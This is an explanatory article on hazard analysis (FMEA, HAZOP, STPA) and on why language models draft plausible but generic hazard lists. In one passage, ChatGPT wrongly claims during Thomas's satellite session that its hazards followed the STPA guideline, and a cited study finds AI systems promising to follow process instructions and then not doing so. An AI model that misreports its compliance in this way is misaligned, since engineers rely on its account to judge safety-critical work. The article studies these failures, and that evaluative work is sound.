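# Plausible but shallow hazard lists from language models

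## What a hazard analysis is for and how a list can be shallow

A hazard analysis is a structured search for ways a system could do harm, done before any accident happens. Engineers run one on aircraft, cars, railways, chemical plants and weapons, and hospitals run one on procedures such as dispensing drugs. The output is usually a table or list of what could go wrong, how, with what result, and what safeguards exist. Since early 2023, engineers have tried using large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to draft these lists. The drafts tend to read well but often contain little about the specific system being analyzed.

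ASEMS Online's *Hazard Identification and Analysis* (2021), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety manual for military equipment, describes hazard analysis as the basis for all other safety activities on a project. The analysis is meant to answer the question "What Hazards and Accidents might affect this system and how ..." Designers turn the answers into safety requirements and use them to choose between design options. Project staff enter each hazard in a hazard log, which ASEMS Online describes as the principal means of tracking hazards and the decisions that follow from them. The results also go into the safety case, which is the argument and evidence that the system is safe enough to enter service. The ministry warns that mistakes in the analysis are hard to correct once requirements and design decisions depend on them.

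### Loss, hazard, cause and safeguard

Safety engineers distinguish between losses, hazards, causes and safeguards, terms that people often mix up in everyday speech. A loss is the harm that the analysis is meant to prevent, such as death, injury, damage or mission failure. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) defines a hazard as a system state or set of conditions that leads to a loss in a worst-case environment. A cause is an event or condition that can lead to a hazard. A safeguard is a design feature, device or procedure meant to prevent a hazard or limit its harm.

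In the example of a household hot-water tank, the loss is a scalded child and the hazard is water leaving the bathroom tap at 70 °C. Nothing happens if the bathroom is empty. The "worst-case surroundings" are a toddler alone at the tap, who would be scalded within seconds. A thermostat stuck on is a cause, and a valve that blends in cold water before the tap is a safeguard.

Confusing a hazard with one of its causes can leave an analysis incomplete. Someone who writes "thermostat failure" in the hazard column has named one cause of scalding water and may never look for others, such as a householder turning the dial up or a plumber removing the mixing valve. Leveson and Thomas count "brake failure" and "operator is distracted" among the common mistakes because an analyst who names a component-level cause too early easily overlooks less obvious ones.

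### Three methods

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from a system's parts. For each component, the analyst asks how it can fail, why, with what effect, how anyone would notice, and what protects against it. NASA notes that this requires a fairly detailed design. ASEMS Online's *FMEA/FMECA* reproduces some entries for a ship's ballast system. In one, debris blocks a sea chest, an opening in the hull through which the ship draws seawater, so the ballast tanks do not fill and the ship loses stability. The crew can spot the problem from the tank-level readings, and three other sea chests provide a backup. A good entry is this detailed. However, analysts generally consider failures one at a time, so the method can miss important combinations.

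FMEA teams often score severity (how bad), occurrence (how likely) and detection (how likely the failure is to escape notice, so 10 is the worst) from 1 to 10, then multiply the three into a risk priority number. In a hospital example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017), a doctor stops a drug but the patient may go on receiving it. The team scores occurrence at 10 and explains in the entry that the pharmacy delivers a full day's doses at once and nobody changes the drawer until the next delivery. It scores detection and severity at 5 each. A score means little without a written description of its scale, because scales vary. The institute's severity score measures the likelihood of severe harm, while the one in the table of steps in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* measures the seriousness of the injury.

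A hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method the chemical company ICI developed in the early 1960s, starts from the process. A team with long experience of the plant works from a full description of it, including drawings and normal operating conditions, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each process parameter. ASEMS Online's *HAZOP* gives the example of a tanker pumping fuel to a ship at 500 litres a minute. For "no flow", the team identifies a closed valve at the pump inlet as a possible cause. The pump then runs dry and may break, leaking fuel into the sea. The fuel may catch fire if there is something to ignite it. The existing safeguards are a trained operator and a local stop button, and the team recommends an automatic cut-out. A good entry records the deviation, cause, consequence and safeguards for this particular pump and hose. HAZOP, too, concentrates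 on single failures.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) examines how a system is controlled. The analyst states the losses and hazards, models which controllers give which commands and what feedback they receive, and then looks for unsafe control actions. A control action is unsafe if giving it, withholding it, mistiming it or holding it for the wrong duration causes a hazard. Finally, the analyst works out why each unsafe action might happen. Leveson and Thomas ask for each entry to state the controller, the type of unsafe action, the command, the context and the linked hazard. In one of their examples, an aircraft's automatic brake controller gives the brake command during a normal takeoff. The entry would be useless without the context, because braking is the controller's normal function and is dangerous here because the aircraft is taking off.

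### One hazard, written twice

Suppose that the hot-water tank stands in a small care home. Here are two invented entries for the same danger. A shallow list might have this one:

> Failure of the temperature control system may lead to overheating and injury to users. Operators should ensure regular maintenance and appropriate safety mechanisms.

An analyst who had looked at the pipework might write this instead:

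> The thermometer sits in the outlet pipe, a metre from the tank. Overnight nobody runs a tap, so the water in that pipe cools to room temperature. The controller treats the reading as the temperature of the tank and keeps the heater on. In the morning, near-boiling water scalds the hand of the first resident to use the bathroom.

The generic version is true, but it is also true of ovens, greenhouses and battery packs, and nobody could use it to change the design. The specific version gives the component, the operating condition, the causal path and the loss. An engineer can check it in one night with a second thermometer and fix it by moving the sensor into the tank. No part has failed. The thermometer is accurate, the controller follows its rule and the heater heats, so the "regular maintenance" in the generic entry would find nothing wrong.

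The entries in a shallow hazard list read well but carry little information about the particular system analysed. Entries can be brief or abstract without being shallow. Leveson and Thomas advise starting with a few broad hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, and they approve of "Aircraft violate minimum separation standards in flight". That hazard would fit any airliner, but it states the exact condition to avoid, and the later steps fill in the detail. They reject "Aircraft experiences unsafe flight", which only repeats "unsafe", the word that needed defining.

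Real pairs usually differ less starkly than the invented one. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent models on industrial records in which a car produces drive force that nobody asked for. In one case the car is doing 40 km/h on an urban road, 33 metres behind a vehicle doing 20 km/h. In the engineers' entry, the car is going downhill and hits the vehicle 33 metres ahead. In the model's entry, it accelerates on "a straight urban road" and rear-ends the vehicle in front. The model's entry has the right malfunction and collision but omits the distance and the slope, which both affect whether the driver can stop in time. The model was given the distance in the scenario. The scenario as printed doesn't mention a slope, so that omission may not be the model's fault.

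### Five faults

Shallow lists have generic hazards, missing interactions, wrong causes, repetition and unfounded ratings, in varying proportions. Several of these faults appeared in an early experiment, reported in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* Diemert and Weber (2023) asked ChatGPT 78 questions about three versions of a simple water heater and sorted the words in its answers into useful, correct but not useful, and incorrect.

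A generic hazard is an entry that would be equally true of most systems of the same kind. In preliminary runs, when Diemert and Weber's prompt did not say that there were no other dangerous events, ChatGPT added some, including water freezing in the tank. Freezing is a standard hazard for anything that holds water, but the tank could not freeze under the system description they eventually used, which keeps the surroundings above 0 °C and the incoming water at 5 °C or warmer. The preliminary prompts may have lacked those limits.

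Interaction hazards arise from how parts, people or software act on one another, and can occur without any part failing, as in the care home. The standard example is the Mars Polar Lander. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes how the legs vibrated as they deployed, causing the sensors to send a touchdown signal, and the computer shut off the thrusters while the craft was still in the air. An analyst could list every component failure on the lander and still miss this hazard.

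Wrong causes are those that do not exist in the system or that belong to another hazard. Answers about the heater from the January 2023 version of ChatGPT included the statement that the inflow valve has no effect on the temperature of the outgoing water. But incoming water can cool the tank. The example illustrates the fault but does not measure how common it is now.

Repetition means listing one hazard under several headings, so a list of thirty entries may contain only twelve distinct hazards. Diemert and Weber put repeated statements in their "correct but not useful" category, along with unrequested safety advice and other padding. The category accounted for 38% of all the words.

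Carmakers rate severity, exposure (how often the situation arises) and controllability (how well people can avoid the harm), then use these ratings to determine an integrity level, which sets how strict the safety requirements must be. In another case from Wu and colleagues, a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead of a car that is already slowing down. The engineers rated controllability C1, while the model rated it C3, which means much harder to control. That difference alone moved the integrity level from B to D. A rating is unfounded when nothing in the entry supports it, as when an entry gives only "C3" and no reasoning that a reader could dispute.

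### False entries and omissions

The ministry's guidance warns that analysts who don't know the system and how it is used will probably miss important hazards or put unrealistic ones in the log. A reviewer can spot a false entry more easily than a missing one, because the false entry is on the page. Anyone with the piping diagram, for example, can check the statement about the inflow valve and cross it out. Reviewers can also see generic wording, duplicates and unexplained scores.

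An omission is a real hazard or cause that is missing from the list. Reviewers have no entry to check, so they can find it only by redoing some of the analysis, which is a large part of why they have trouble with omissions. A false hazard mostly wastes effort, though it can also draw attention away from real ones. But a hazard that nobody identifies can bypass the rest of the risk management process, including all its safeguards, as Turner points out in *Risk Assessing the Risk Identification Process* (2019).

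A well-structured hazard analysis makes some omissions visible. STPA links each unsafe control action to a hazard and each hazard to a loss, so reviewers can see when a loss has no hazard attached. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model. It includes losing these links among the tool's own hazards, because without them reviewers cannot detect coverage gaps or unjustified items. But links help only with what somebody has already named, so they cannot reveal a loss that nobody wrote down.

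The distinction also limits what the experiments can show. Diemert and Weber classified only what ChatGPT wrote, so their percentages don't measure the hazards it left out. Wu and colleagues supplied the malfunction in advance, and the "context omission" they report as a leading error refers to details missing from an entry, such as the 33 metres, not whole hazards. Counting missing hazards requires a reference list from experts or accident records, and that list may also have gaps.

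### Why people ask for the whole list at once

A one-shot prompt describes the system in a few lines and asks the model to "list hazards". This is attractive partly because a HAZOP takes up the time of specialists from several disciplines, and the ministry's guidance describes component-level FMEA as potentially "boring and repetitive". *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to Reliable Hazard Identification*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, describes expert workshops and repeated reviews as a bottleneck that gets worse as systems grow more complex. Hazard identification also resembles brainstorming, and language models produce candidate scenarios very quickly. Earlier attempts to automate the work needed skilled analysts to build formal models first, as Diemert and Weber recount, whereas a chatbot needs only a paragraph of English.

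Researchers have mostly used the models more narrowly than this. Diemert and Weber asked about one command and one dangerous event at a time and left the conclusions to a human analyst. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), an STPA of how AI developers deploy their most advanced systems, used a model to draft loss scenarios for each unsafe control action, so the analysis already had its structure before the model was used. Fraunhofer IKS objects to free-form use because the output is often inconsistent in structure, hard to trace back to the inputs and difficult to review systematically. The input may also be sparse. The entries for the ballast tanks and the fuel pump depended on drawings, operating conditions and people who knew the equipment, but a model given only a few lines of description has to fill the table from what it has learned about such systems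 in general.

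## Hazards that would fit any system of the kind

John Thomas, an MIT engineer who co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, had heard of teams using ChatGPT to perform STPA on safety-critical systems but found no careful study of how well that worked. *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (Thomas, 2024) presents excerpts from a session in which he tried it. Thomas uploaded the handbook and asked ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a telecommunications satellite. ChatGPT returned a list that it introduced as "specifically tailored for such systems".

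One hazard on the list was "Thermal Control System Malfunction", which overheats or overcools the satellite's components and may damage sensitive equipment. Electric cars and data centres also have thermal control systems that can malfunction and damage sensitive equipment. The entry also names a component failure, which the uploaded handbook treats as a cause and not a hazard. Many of the other entries were similarly general. Thomas found no entry that met the handbook's definition of a hazard or followed its sentence pattern.

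The second prompt told ChatGPT to follow the pattern and to treat the satellite as the system. The new list included "Satellite's onboard processing unit fails to execute command and control operations correctly". The word "Satellite" now came first, as the pattern requires, but the hazard still described a component failure. ChatGPT incorrectly said that the hazards followed the STPA guideline and focused on system states.

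Corrections went slowly. When Thomas pointed out an error, ChatGPT made the smallest change that addressed it and left related errors alone. When asked to start again, it kept editing its first answer. It applied a handbook rule after a reminder, then broke the same rule later in the chat. Explaining the concept had little effect. Dictating the exact words worked but took a long time. Some answers seemed to combine phrases from published STPA examples, including outdated or faulty ones that break the handbook's rules.

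After 22 prompts, about two hours and 6,400 words, ChatGPT had produced two usable hazards of one sentence each: the satellite enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit, and it cannot collect or return its mission data. Thomas estimates that a person new to STPA needs 20 to 30 minutes to learn this part of the method and 10 to 20 minutes to do it. Human analysts of earlier satellites had identified both hazards and a third that ChatGPT never found, in which the satellite exposes people or sensitive equipment to radiated, toxic or energetic emissions. This can happen without a malfunction, for example when a technician stands in front of a working transmitter, so a list of malfunctions is unlikely to include it.

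Thomas tested the 2024 version of ChatGPT on one system, deliberately using plain prompts that other people had proposed, and thought later versions would probably do better. The two-hour figure is therefore a poor guide to current models. The system was a generic satellite with no stated orbit, payload or ground station, so ChatGPT had no local detail to leave out. All three of the human analysts' hazards would also fit almost any communications satellite. ChatGPT did have a set of written rules, but it kept returning to the more familiar pattern of listing what can break.

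Other researchers who had chatbots do STPA without human help also found problems. Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, applied ChatGPT to a car's automatic emergency brake and to a system for managing electricity demand, and concluded that ChatGPT may not be reliable enough without human intervention. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, found weaknesses in both ChatGPT's and Gemini's analyses, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive and kept closer to the prompt.

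### Similar wording, few valid scenarios

A plant diagram gives a model something specific to work from. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model) one piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows a plant's vessels, pipes, valves and instruments. Using the same standard prompt, each model wrote HAZOP worksheets running to dozens of pages. The researchers compared these with a worksheet that experts had prepared.

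All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet. The score was an F1, which combines the proportion of the model's output that matches the reference with the proportion of the reference that the output covers. But the share of valid scenarios ranged from only 0.19 to 0.37. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet, and even at the highest rate fewer than 13 would have been valid.

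The two measures can diverge this far because HAZOP worksheets follow a fixed form, with the same column headings, guide words and stock phrases about valves, flow and pressure. Suppose an expert writes that pressure in a separator rises because the gas outlet valve fails closed, and a model writes that it rises because the valve fails open. A measure of textual similarity will probably rate the two sentences as close because they differ by only one word. But the model's version is backwards, since opening the outlet lets gas out and lowers the pressure.

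Similarity scores can also be high for texts that have little in common. *BERTScore* (2019) introduced a widely used metric that compares numerical representations of words. Its scores can run from -1 to 1 but in practice fall in a much narrower band. The paper therefore estimates a floor, b, from a million random sentence pairs and rescales each raw score R as (R - b) / (1 - b). If random pairs scored 0.80, a raw score of 0.86 would become 0.30. The scores in Lee and colleagues' study may or may not have a high floor, depending on the metric, but a HAZOP study could measure the floor by scoring an expert worksheet for a different plant against the same reference. If that worksheet scored close to 86%, the score would mostly reflect that both documents were HAZOP worksheets.

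Researchers still have reasons for using similarity. Liang and Sin (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation*, note that few industrial worksheets are available for reference. Their system produces about 200 worksheet rows in 20 minutes, and they rely on experts to assess the quality. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) measures how plausible a generated accident is by its similarity to events in a voluntary aviation reporting system. The paper acknowledges that other text metrics could give different results, and that the reports underrepresent catastrophes because people mostly report what they survived. Scenarios score highest on this kind of measure when they resemble past events, so it is poor at detecting generic hazards.

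Lee and colleagues' validity figures don't measure how many entries are generic either, because a scenario can be specific and still invalid. Their finding that the models' safeguards leaned heavily towards procedural measures is more relevant. Anyone can recommend operator training or regular inspection without looking at the diagram, but proposing a relief valve for a particular vessel requires knowing what feeds the vessel and what already protects it.

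### Facts missing from the prompt

The University of Cambridge's *Why AI can't write risk assessments (and why humans still matter)* (2025) describes a small exercise run that year by its chemical engineering department. The communications team asked ChatGPT for a risk assessment of a simple hypothetical experiment with hydrochloric acid, without saying where it would take place or giving any other context. ChatGPT wrote one for a secondary school. It gave the location as "School Science Laboratory" and advised disposing of the acid under school or local guidelines for chemical waste, whereas the department's own laboratories contain pathogens, high-powered lasers and superconducting magnets.

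Jessica Fitzgibbon, the departmental safety manager, said AI output is "not specific and a risk assessment has to be". Fitzgibbon explained that the department does work nobody has done before, so the model cannot contain it. That is true of the training data, but a user can describe new work in the prompt. Nobody told ChatGPT which building the acid was in, so the exercise shows how it fills a gap but not what it would have done with a full description. The problem extends beyond laboratories. In September 2026 WorkSafeNB, New Brunswick's workplace safety regulator, listed common errors in AI-written safety policies and reminded employers that using AI does not replace due diligence, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *WorkSafeNB warns employers* (2026).

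A gap in the prompt leads to a generic answer because a language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using the text so far and the patterns it learned in training to compute a probability for every possible next token. Words about lasers become more likely if the prompt mentions "the laser laboratory on the second floor". But if it mentions only "hydrochloric acid" and "risk assessment", the probabilities depend on where those phrases usually occur together, which is likely to include school chemistry.

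*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) measures a simple version of this effect. It estimates how strongly a model's predictions depend on the overall frequency of each token, on a scale from 0 (no dependence) to 1 (full dependence). Across 200 Wikipedia passages, dependence fell as the models read further into a passage, but it stayed high when the researchers shuffled the tokens into nonsense. When they switched to a different passage midway, dependence jumped back up and then fell again. This suggests that dependence falls because of the information in the text, not its length, so padding a prompt with company boilerplate probably won't make the hazards more specific. Applying the result to hazards is a large extrapolation, though, because the experiment only concerns word frequencies.

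A model that lacks the facts can reasonably give a general answer. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026), which studies how specific model answers are, describes generic answers as "weaker but not wrong". If the right answer is Victoria, "a region in Australia" is also true, and "a place" is even harder to get wrong. A generic hazard such as "Contact with the acid may cause burns" is similarly hard to get wrong, because it is true in any laboratory.

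### Facts the model has but does not use

Missing information cannot explain all of these failures. Thomas gave ChatGPT the handbook, and its output still broke the handbook's rules. Wu and colleagues included the 33-metre gap between the cars in their input, but the model's hazard entry left it out.

A model must take several steps before a supplied fact can shape an entry. The care home's hot-water tank, for example, has its thermometer in the outlet pipe. The model must pick that fact out of the description, connect it with another (nobody runs a tap overnight), work out that the reading will fall while the tank stays hot, and write this down instead of something more familiar. It can fail at any of these steps. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) separates failures to locate evidence from failures to combine it. When models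 received the full text, they failed to locate the evidence in only 0.5% to 1.5% of the sampled answers. Finding the thermometer in the description may therefore be easier than the steps that follow.

Models also tend to do worse when the surrounding text is longer. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested two small open models and found that, in nearly every case, their accuracy on problems fell more than their ability to retrieve the relevant text. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026), the median loss of accuracy across 26 models was 10.4 percentage points when the supplied documents grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, though one model lost nothing. *Lost-in-the-Later* (2025) found that models draw less on later parts of a text than on earlier ones, even when the later parts are relevant, so a note about the thermometer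 is badly placed on the last page of a long specification.

A model can also rely on its stored knowledge instead of what the user supplies. *GRIP* (2026) describes models that receive retrieved documents but answer much as they would have from the question alone, and it cites analyses in which the problem gets worse as models get larger. *The Direction of Ignorance* found the opposite trend, with larger models relying less on word frequencies. Both could be right, since a large model may depend less on common words and yet have learned enough about hot-water tanks to write a fluent page about them without consulting the description.

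Instructions are a special case of supplied information. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) examines a more recent parallel to the assurance that Thomas received, in which AI systems promise to follow instructions about process and then don't. When the researchers put identical instructions in different places, compliance ranged from 26% for instructions in a tool's description to 65% for repeated instructions. The content of the instruction explained about four times as much of the variation in compliance as its placement did.

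Adding examples to the prompt can make answers worse. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) tested 20 models at five levels of prompt detail, in a task where answers had to fit a surrounding narrative. Moderate detail helped, but average quality dropped at the most detailed level. The researchers suggest that the worked examples drew the models' attention away from the narrative. An engineer who pastes in ten rows from an old HAZOP to show the format may get back hazards that resemble the old ones.

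### Training that favours typical answers

After learning to predict text, most chatbots go through a second stage of training, in which people compare or rate answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that the raters introduce a bias. People tend to like familiar text that is easy to process, so they give typical answers a little extra credit. The researchers call this typicality bias.

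Zhang and colleagues model a rating as the answer's true usefulness plus α times its typicality. They measure typicality as the log-probability that a base model, one trained only to predict text, assigns to the answer. If α is zero, typicality doesn't affect ratings. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same score for correctness. Raters still tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with α at 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model.

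A small bias in ratings can have a large effect on the trained model. Training rewards high ratings and penalises the model for drifting from the base model, with a penalty of strength β. For answers that are equally useful, the best compromise is:

new probability ∝ (base model's probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Since α is positive, γ is greater than 1, so raising probabilities to the power γ shrinks small ones much more than large ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model asked for one cause of scalding water answers "thermostat failure" 60% of the time, "someone removed the mixing valve" 30% and "the sensor in the outlet pipe cools overnight" 10%. By the paper's arithmetic, a γ of 3 raises the thermostat answer to 89% and lowers the mixing valve to 11% and the sensor to less than half a percent. When one answer or a handful take over in this way, researchers call it mode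 collapse.

Zhang and colleagues' argument assumes that the competing answers are equally useful. For the care home they are not, since the sensor entry would lead an engineer to a real defect. But a rater who has never seen the pipework would find both entries plausible and could easily choose the more typical one. It is reasonable to extend the argument to hazard analysis, but Zhang and colleagues tested it on creative writing, simulated dialogue, open-ended questions and synthetic data.

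Their theory also gives a reason to expect less trouble with lists. Asking for one joke about coffee tends to produce the most typical joke, while asking for five tends to produce a variety, and "List hazards" is like asking for five. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking for several answers together with their probabilities, which increased diversity in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 compared with asking for a single answer. This method may add little for someone already asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for all the answers. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o covered 67% of the possible answers in 20 attempts with the plain request and 62% with Zhang and colleagues' method.

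Researchers disagree about how common mode collapse is. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) asked models to choose evenly among options and got the same option in more than 94% of calls. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu that attributes the collapse to preference training, after which 40% to 79% of the questions in one test set drew answers that all had the same meaning. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models are too varied for some datasets, and that variety shrinks at different stages of training in different model families.

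Researchers also disagree about whether different models converge on the same answers. If they do, a second chatbot may not fill the gaps left by the first. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended questions. On average, groups of the 50 most similar answers came from about eight different models. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that the study's baseline was answers to unrelated prompts. Any two answers to the same question will look alike by that standard, as will any two HAZOP worksheets. Some similarity remained under a stricter baseline, and Schaeffer and colleagues leave the larger question of convergence open.

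Eliminating mode collapse would not stop models from listing generic hazards. These studies mostly measure how much answers to the same question vary. A list can include hazards as varied as lightning, legionella and burst pipes and still contain nothing specific to this tank. If the prompt doesn't say where the thermometer is, asking for more unusual hazards will produce the unusual hazards of tanks in general.

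### Telling the causes apart

Changing the prompt should have a different effect under each of the three explanations. To tell them apart, an analyst can pick one hazard that depends on a local fact, such as the position of the thermometer, and see which change makes the model list it.

| Cause | What should bring the hazard onto the list | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt lacks the fact | Adding the fact | Asking for more, or less likely, hazards |
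| The prompt has the fact but the model does not use it | Moving the fact next to the question, or cutting the rest of the document | Adding more documents |
| Training favours typical answers | Asking for many unlikely candidates, or using the base model | Moving the fact |

Asking the model directly where the thermometer is also helps identify the cause. If it answers correctly but its list ignores the consequence of that location, the model had the fact and the failure came at a later step. These tests won't always separate the causes, because the causes can act together and asking for many candidates also gives the model more chances to arrive at the neglected fact.

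Two existing measures would quantify this. *HealthContradict* (2025) asks a model medical questions without context, then again with correct context, and measures the share of initially wrong answers that stay wrong. An analyst could similarly count how many hazards that were generic under a bare prompt stay generic when the prompt includes the relevant facts. If 15 out of 20 do, missing information is not the main cause. *Lost-in-the-Later* splits each answer into small statements and sorts them by whether they follow from the supplied text or come from the model's memory. A hazard list drawn almost entirely from memory would look the same whatever system the user described.

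The Cambridge exercise, Thomas's session and Lee and colleagues' study each kept the information about the system fixed, so none of them can separate the possible causes of generic hazards. Most likely, the Cambridge exercise produced a school laboratory because the prompt didn't describe the room, and Thomas got component failures despite having supplied the rules. Thomas's output would look the same whether the model didn't use the instructions or was pulled towards typical answers.

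### The substitution test

A reviewer can check for generic entries, without knowing what caused them, by replacing the system's name with another system's and seeing whether the entry still reads as true. ChatGPT's entry on thermal control still does when only "satellite" is changed to "electric car". "The satellite enters an unstable or unrecoverable orbit" doesn't read as true of an electric car, but it does of another satellite. The care-home entry is wrong even for the home next door if the thermometer there sits inside the tank.

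The most demanding substitute is a closely related system, such as the previous model of the same pump or the same process at another site. The reviewer should also remove part numbers and tags before swapping, because a model can attach "V-101" to a sentence that would be true of any vessel. In its second list for Thomas, ChatGPT put the word "Satellite" at the front and changed little else. If an entry still holds after the swap, the reviewer can ask whether any difference between the two systems affects that hazard. Sometimes none does, and the entry is already specific enough.

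Analysts can run the same test on the model itself. They write two descriptions that differ only in one fact that matters to safety, such as the position of the thermometer, and request a hazard list for each in a separate session. Repeating each request a few times shows how much the lists vary by chance. If the lists for the two descriptions differ no more than repeated lists for the same description, the fact had no visible effect on the output.

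The test measures how specific an entry is, and a specific entry can be false. An invented cause that names a real valve will pass. Some entries that fail the test describe real dangers. Every hot-water tank can scald someone, and every vessel that a worker can climb into may hold air that is unsafe to breathe. Deleting such entries would leave real hazards off the list, which is worse than describing them generically. Hydrochloric acid burns skin in both a school and a Cambridge laboratory, so that entry should stay on both lists, but it needs the concentration, the volume, what people will be doing with the acid and how far they are from the nearest emergency shower.

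## Hazards missed because they arise between components

A hazard list made by examining the hot-water system one part at a time would omit the scalding hazard in the care home, because every part works and the hazard arises from how the thermometer, controller and heater interact overnight.

### Ten parts, 45 pairs

Suppose the analyst divides the hot-water system into ten parts: inlet valve, tank, heater, thermometer, controller, outlet pipe, pump, mixing valve, tap and the person at the tap. A part-by-part list needs ten headings, but the parts form 45 pairs and 120 triples. The care-home hazard involves one of those triples. With thirty parts, the list needs thirty headings, but there are 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Operating conditions multiply the possibilities again, since the three parts in the care-home hazard are harmless at noon, when the taps are running.

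Most of these groups don't matter. For example, the controller sends nothing to the mixing valve. An analyst with a diagram of which part acts on which can follow the arrows and skip the other combinations, which is roughly how STPA works. Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* that a small system with five components and 20 control actions could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe action or a hazard comes about. That is a lot of writing for five components, but the total grows with the number of control actions rather than the number of possible groups.

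A diagram only helps with connections that somebody has drawn. Leveson and Thomas describe a car-rental company in Washington State that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. When customers took the cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. The device and the ferries both worked as designed, and a diagram of the car would probably not have shown the hazard because it would not have included a ferry.

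### Accidents with nothing broken

According to Leveson and Thomas, analyzing a system part by part works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as they do in the whole, and have no feedback loops or other indirect effects on one another. Any interactions must also be simple enough to examine in pairs and add up. An engineer can find a machine's weight this way, by weighing the pieces separately, but the method doesn't suit a thermostat-controlled water heater because the heater and thermostat form a feedback loop.

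Software has made such systems common. In one of the handbook's cases, Navy aircraft were ferrying missiles, and a pilot aimed at the aircraft in front and fired a dummy missile as a planned test. Apparently nobody knew that the software would substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile from a better position. A list of component failures would not have helped, because the pilot, the software and the missile all did what they were supposed to.

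A list can also name the component failure behind an interaction hazard and still miss the hazard. In 2012 a Tupolev airliner touched down softly in Moscow in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft after landing, would not deploy. The pilots expected them to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. Without the reversers, that power accelerated the aircraft, and it hit a highway embankment. A component list might well include "thrust reversers do not deploy", with a longer landing run as the effect, but miss the acceleration because it depends on how the pilots respond.

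Even when a part breaks, the cause may be in another component. At the University of Graz, the rudder pedals in a flight simulator kept breaking, although identical pedals in the real aircraft did not. The simulator software left out the slight nose-down movement that pilots feel as an aircraft comes to a stop. Without that cue, they braked harder and for longer. An FMEA could correctly list "pedal breaks" and recommend a stronger pedal, but the better fix was to change the software.

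Analysts using FMEA and HAZOP mostly consider failures one at a time, and a language model trained on published worksheets may have learned to do the same. That would fit John Thomas's experience with the satellite, where ChatGPT kept returning to things that could malfunction.

### Three water heaters

An early experiment by Diemert and Weber (2023) measured how well a model performs as a system gains parts and connections. The simplest system is a water heater with a controller, a heating element, a tank and a thermometer. The controller turns the heating element on and off to hold the water at a set temperature. The more complex versions add valves on the flow in and out of the tank, and a second feedback loop in the physical equipment, such as a heat exchanger.

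Diemert and Weber gave ChatGPT a four-part description of each version. The first part named the elements, and the second used short template sentences to state how they relate. The third gave constraints, such as incoming water between 5 °C and 60 °C, and the fourth defined the dangerous events, such as outgoing water above 90 °C. They left out some constraints on purpose to see how ChatGPT would respond to an incomplete description.

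Diemert and Weber then asked yes-or-no questions based on STPA's guide phrases. Each question paired one command with one dangerous event, such as whether giving the command too early could cause the event. They asked 6, 28 and 44 questions about the three heaters, 78 in total, and recorded the first reply to each.

Both researchers sorted every word of the replies into their three categories, first separately and then after discussing their differences. Their agreement after discussion was 0.89 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If one still considered a word incorrect and the other thought it correct but not useful, they counted it as incorrect. They dropped words that one called useful and the other incorrect.

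| Heater | Questions | Words counted | Incorrect words | Useful share of the correct words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest | 6 | 856 | 93 (11%) | 55% |
| Middle | 28 | 3,310 | 553 (17%) | 53% |
| Most complex | 44 | 5,090 | 1,828 (36%) | 44% |

The share of incorrect words more than tripled from the simplest heater to the most complex. The average reply shrank from 144 words to 116, so longer answers don't explain the increase. The word counts are more reliable than the paper's percentages of whole replies, at least one of which doesn't match its count. The paper gives 29 of 44 replies as 70%, but 29 of 44 is 66%.

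Diemert and Weber's significance tests overstate the evidence for the first step in the trend because they treat every word as a separate observation, when one false idea can make a whole sentence incorrect. Comparing whole replies is safer. The average reply contained about 16 incorrect words for the simplest heater, 20 for the middle one and 42 for the most complex. Given the spread that the paper reports, the difference between the first two is only about half its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The difference between the middle and most complex heaters is about 2.8 standard errors and is probably real.

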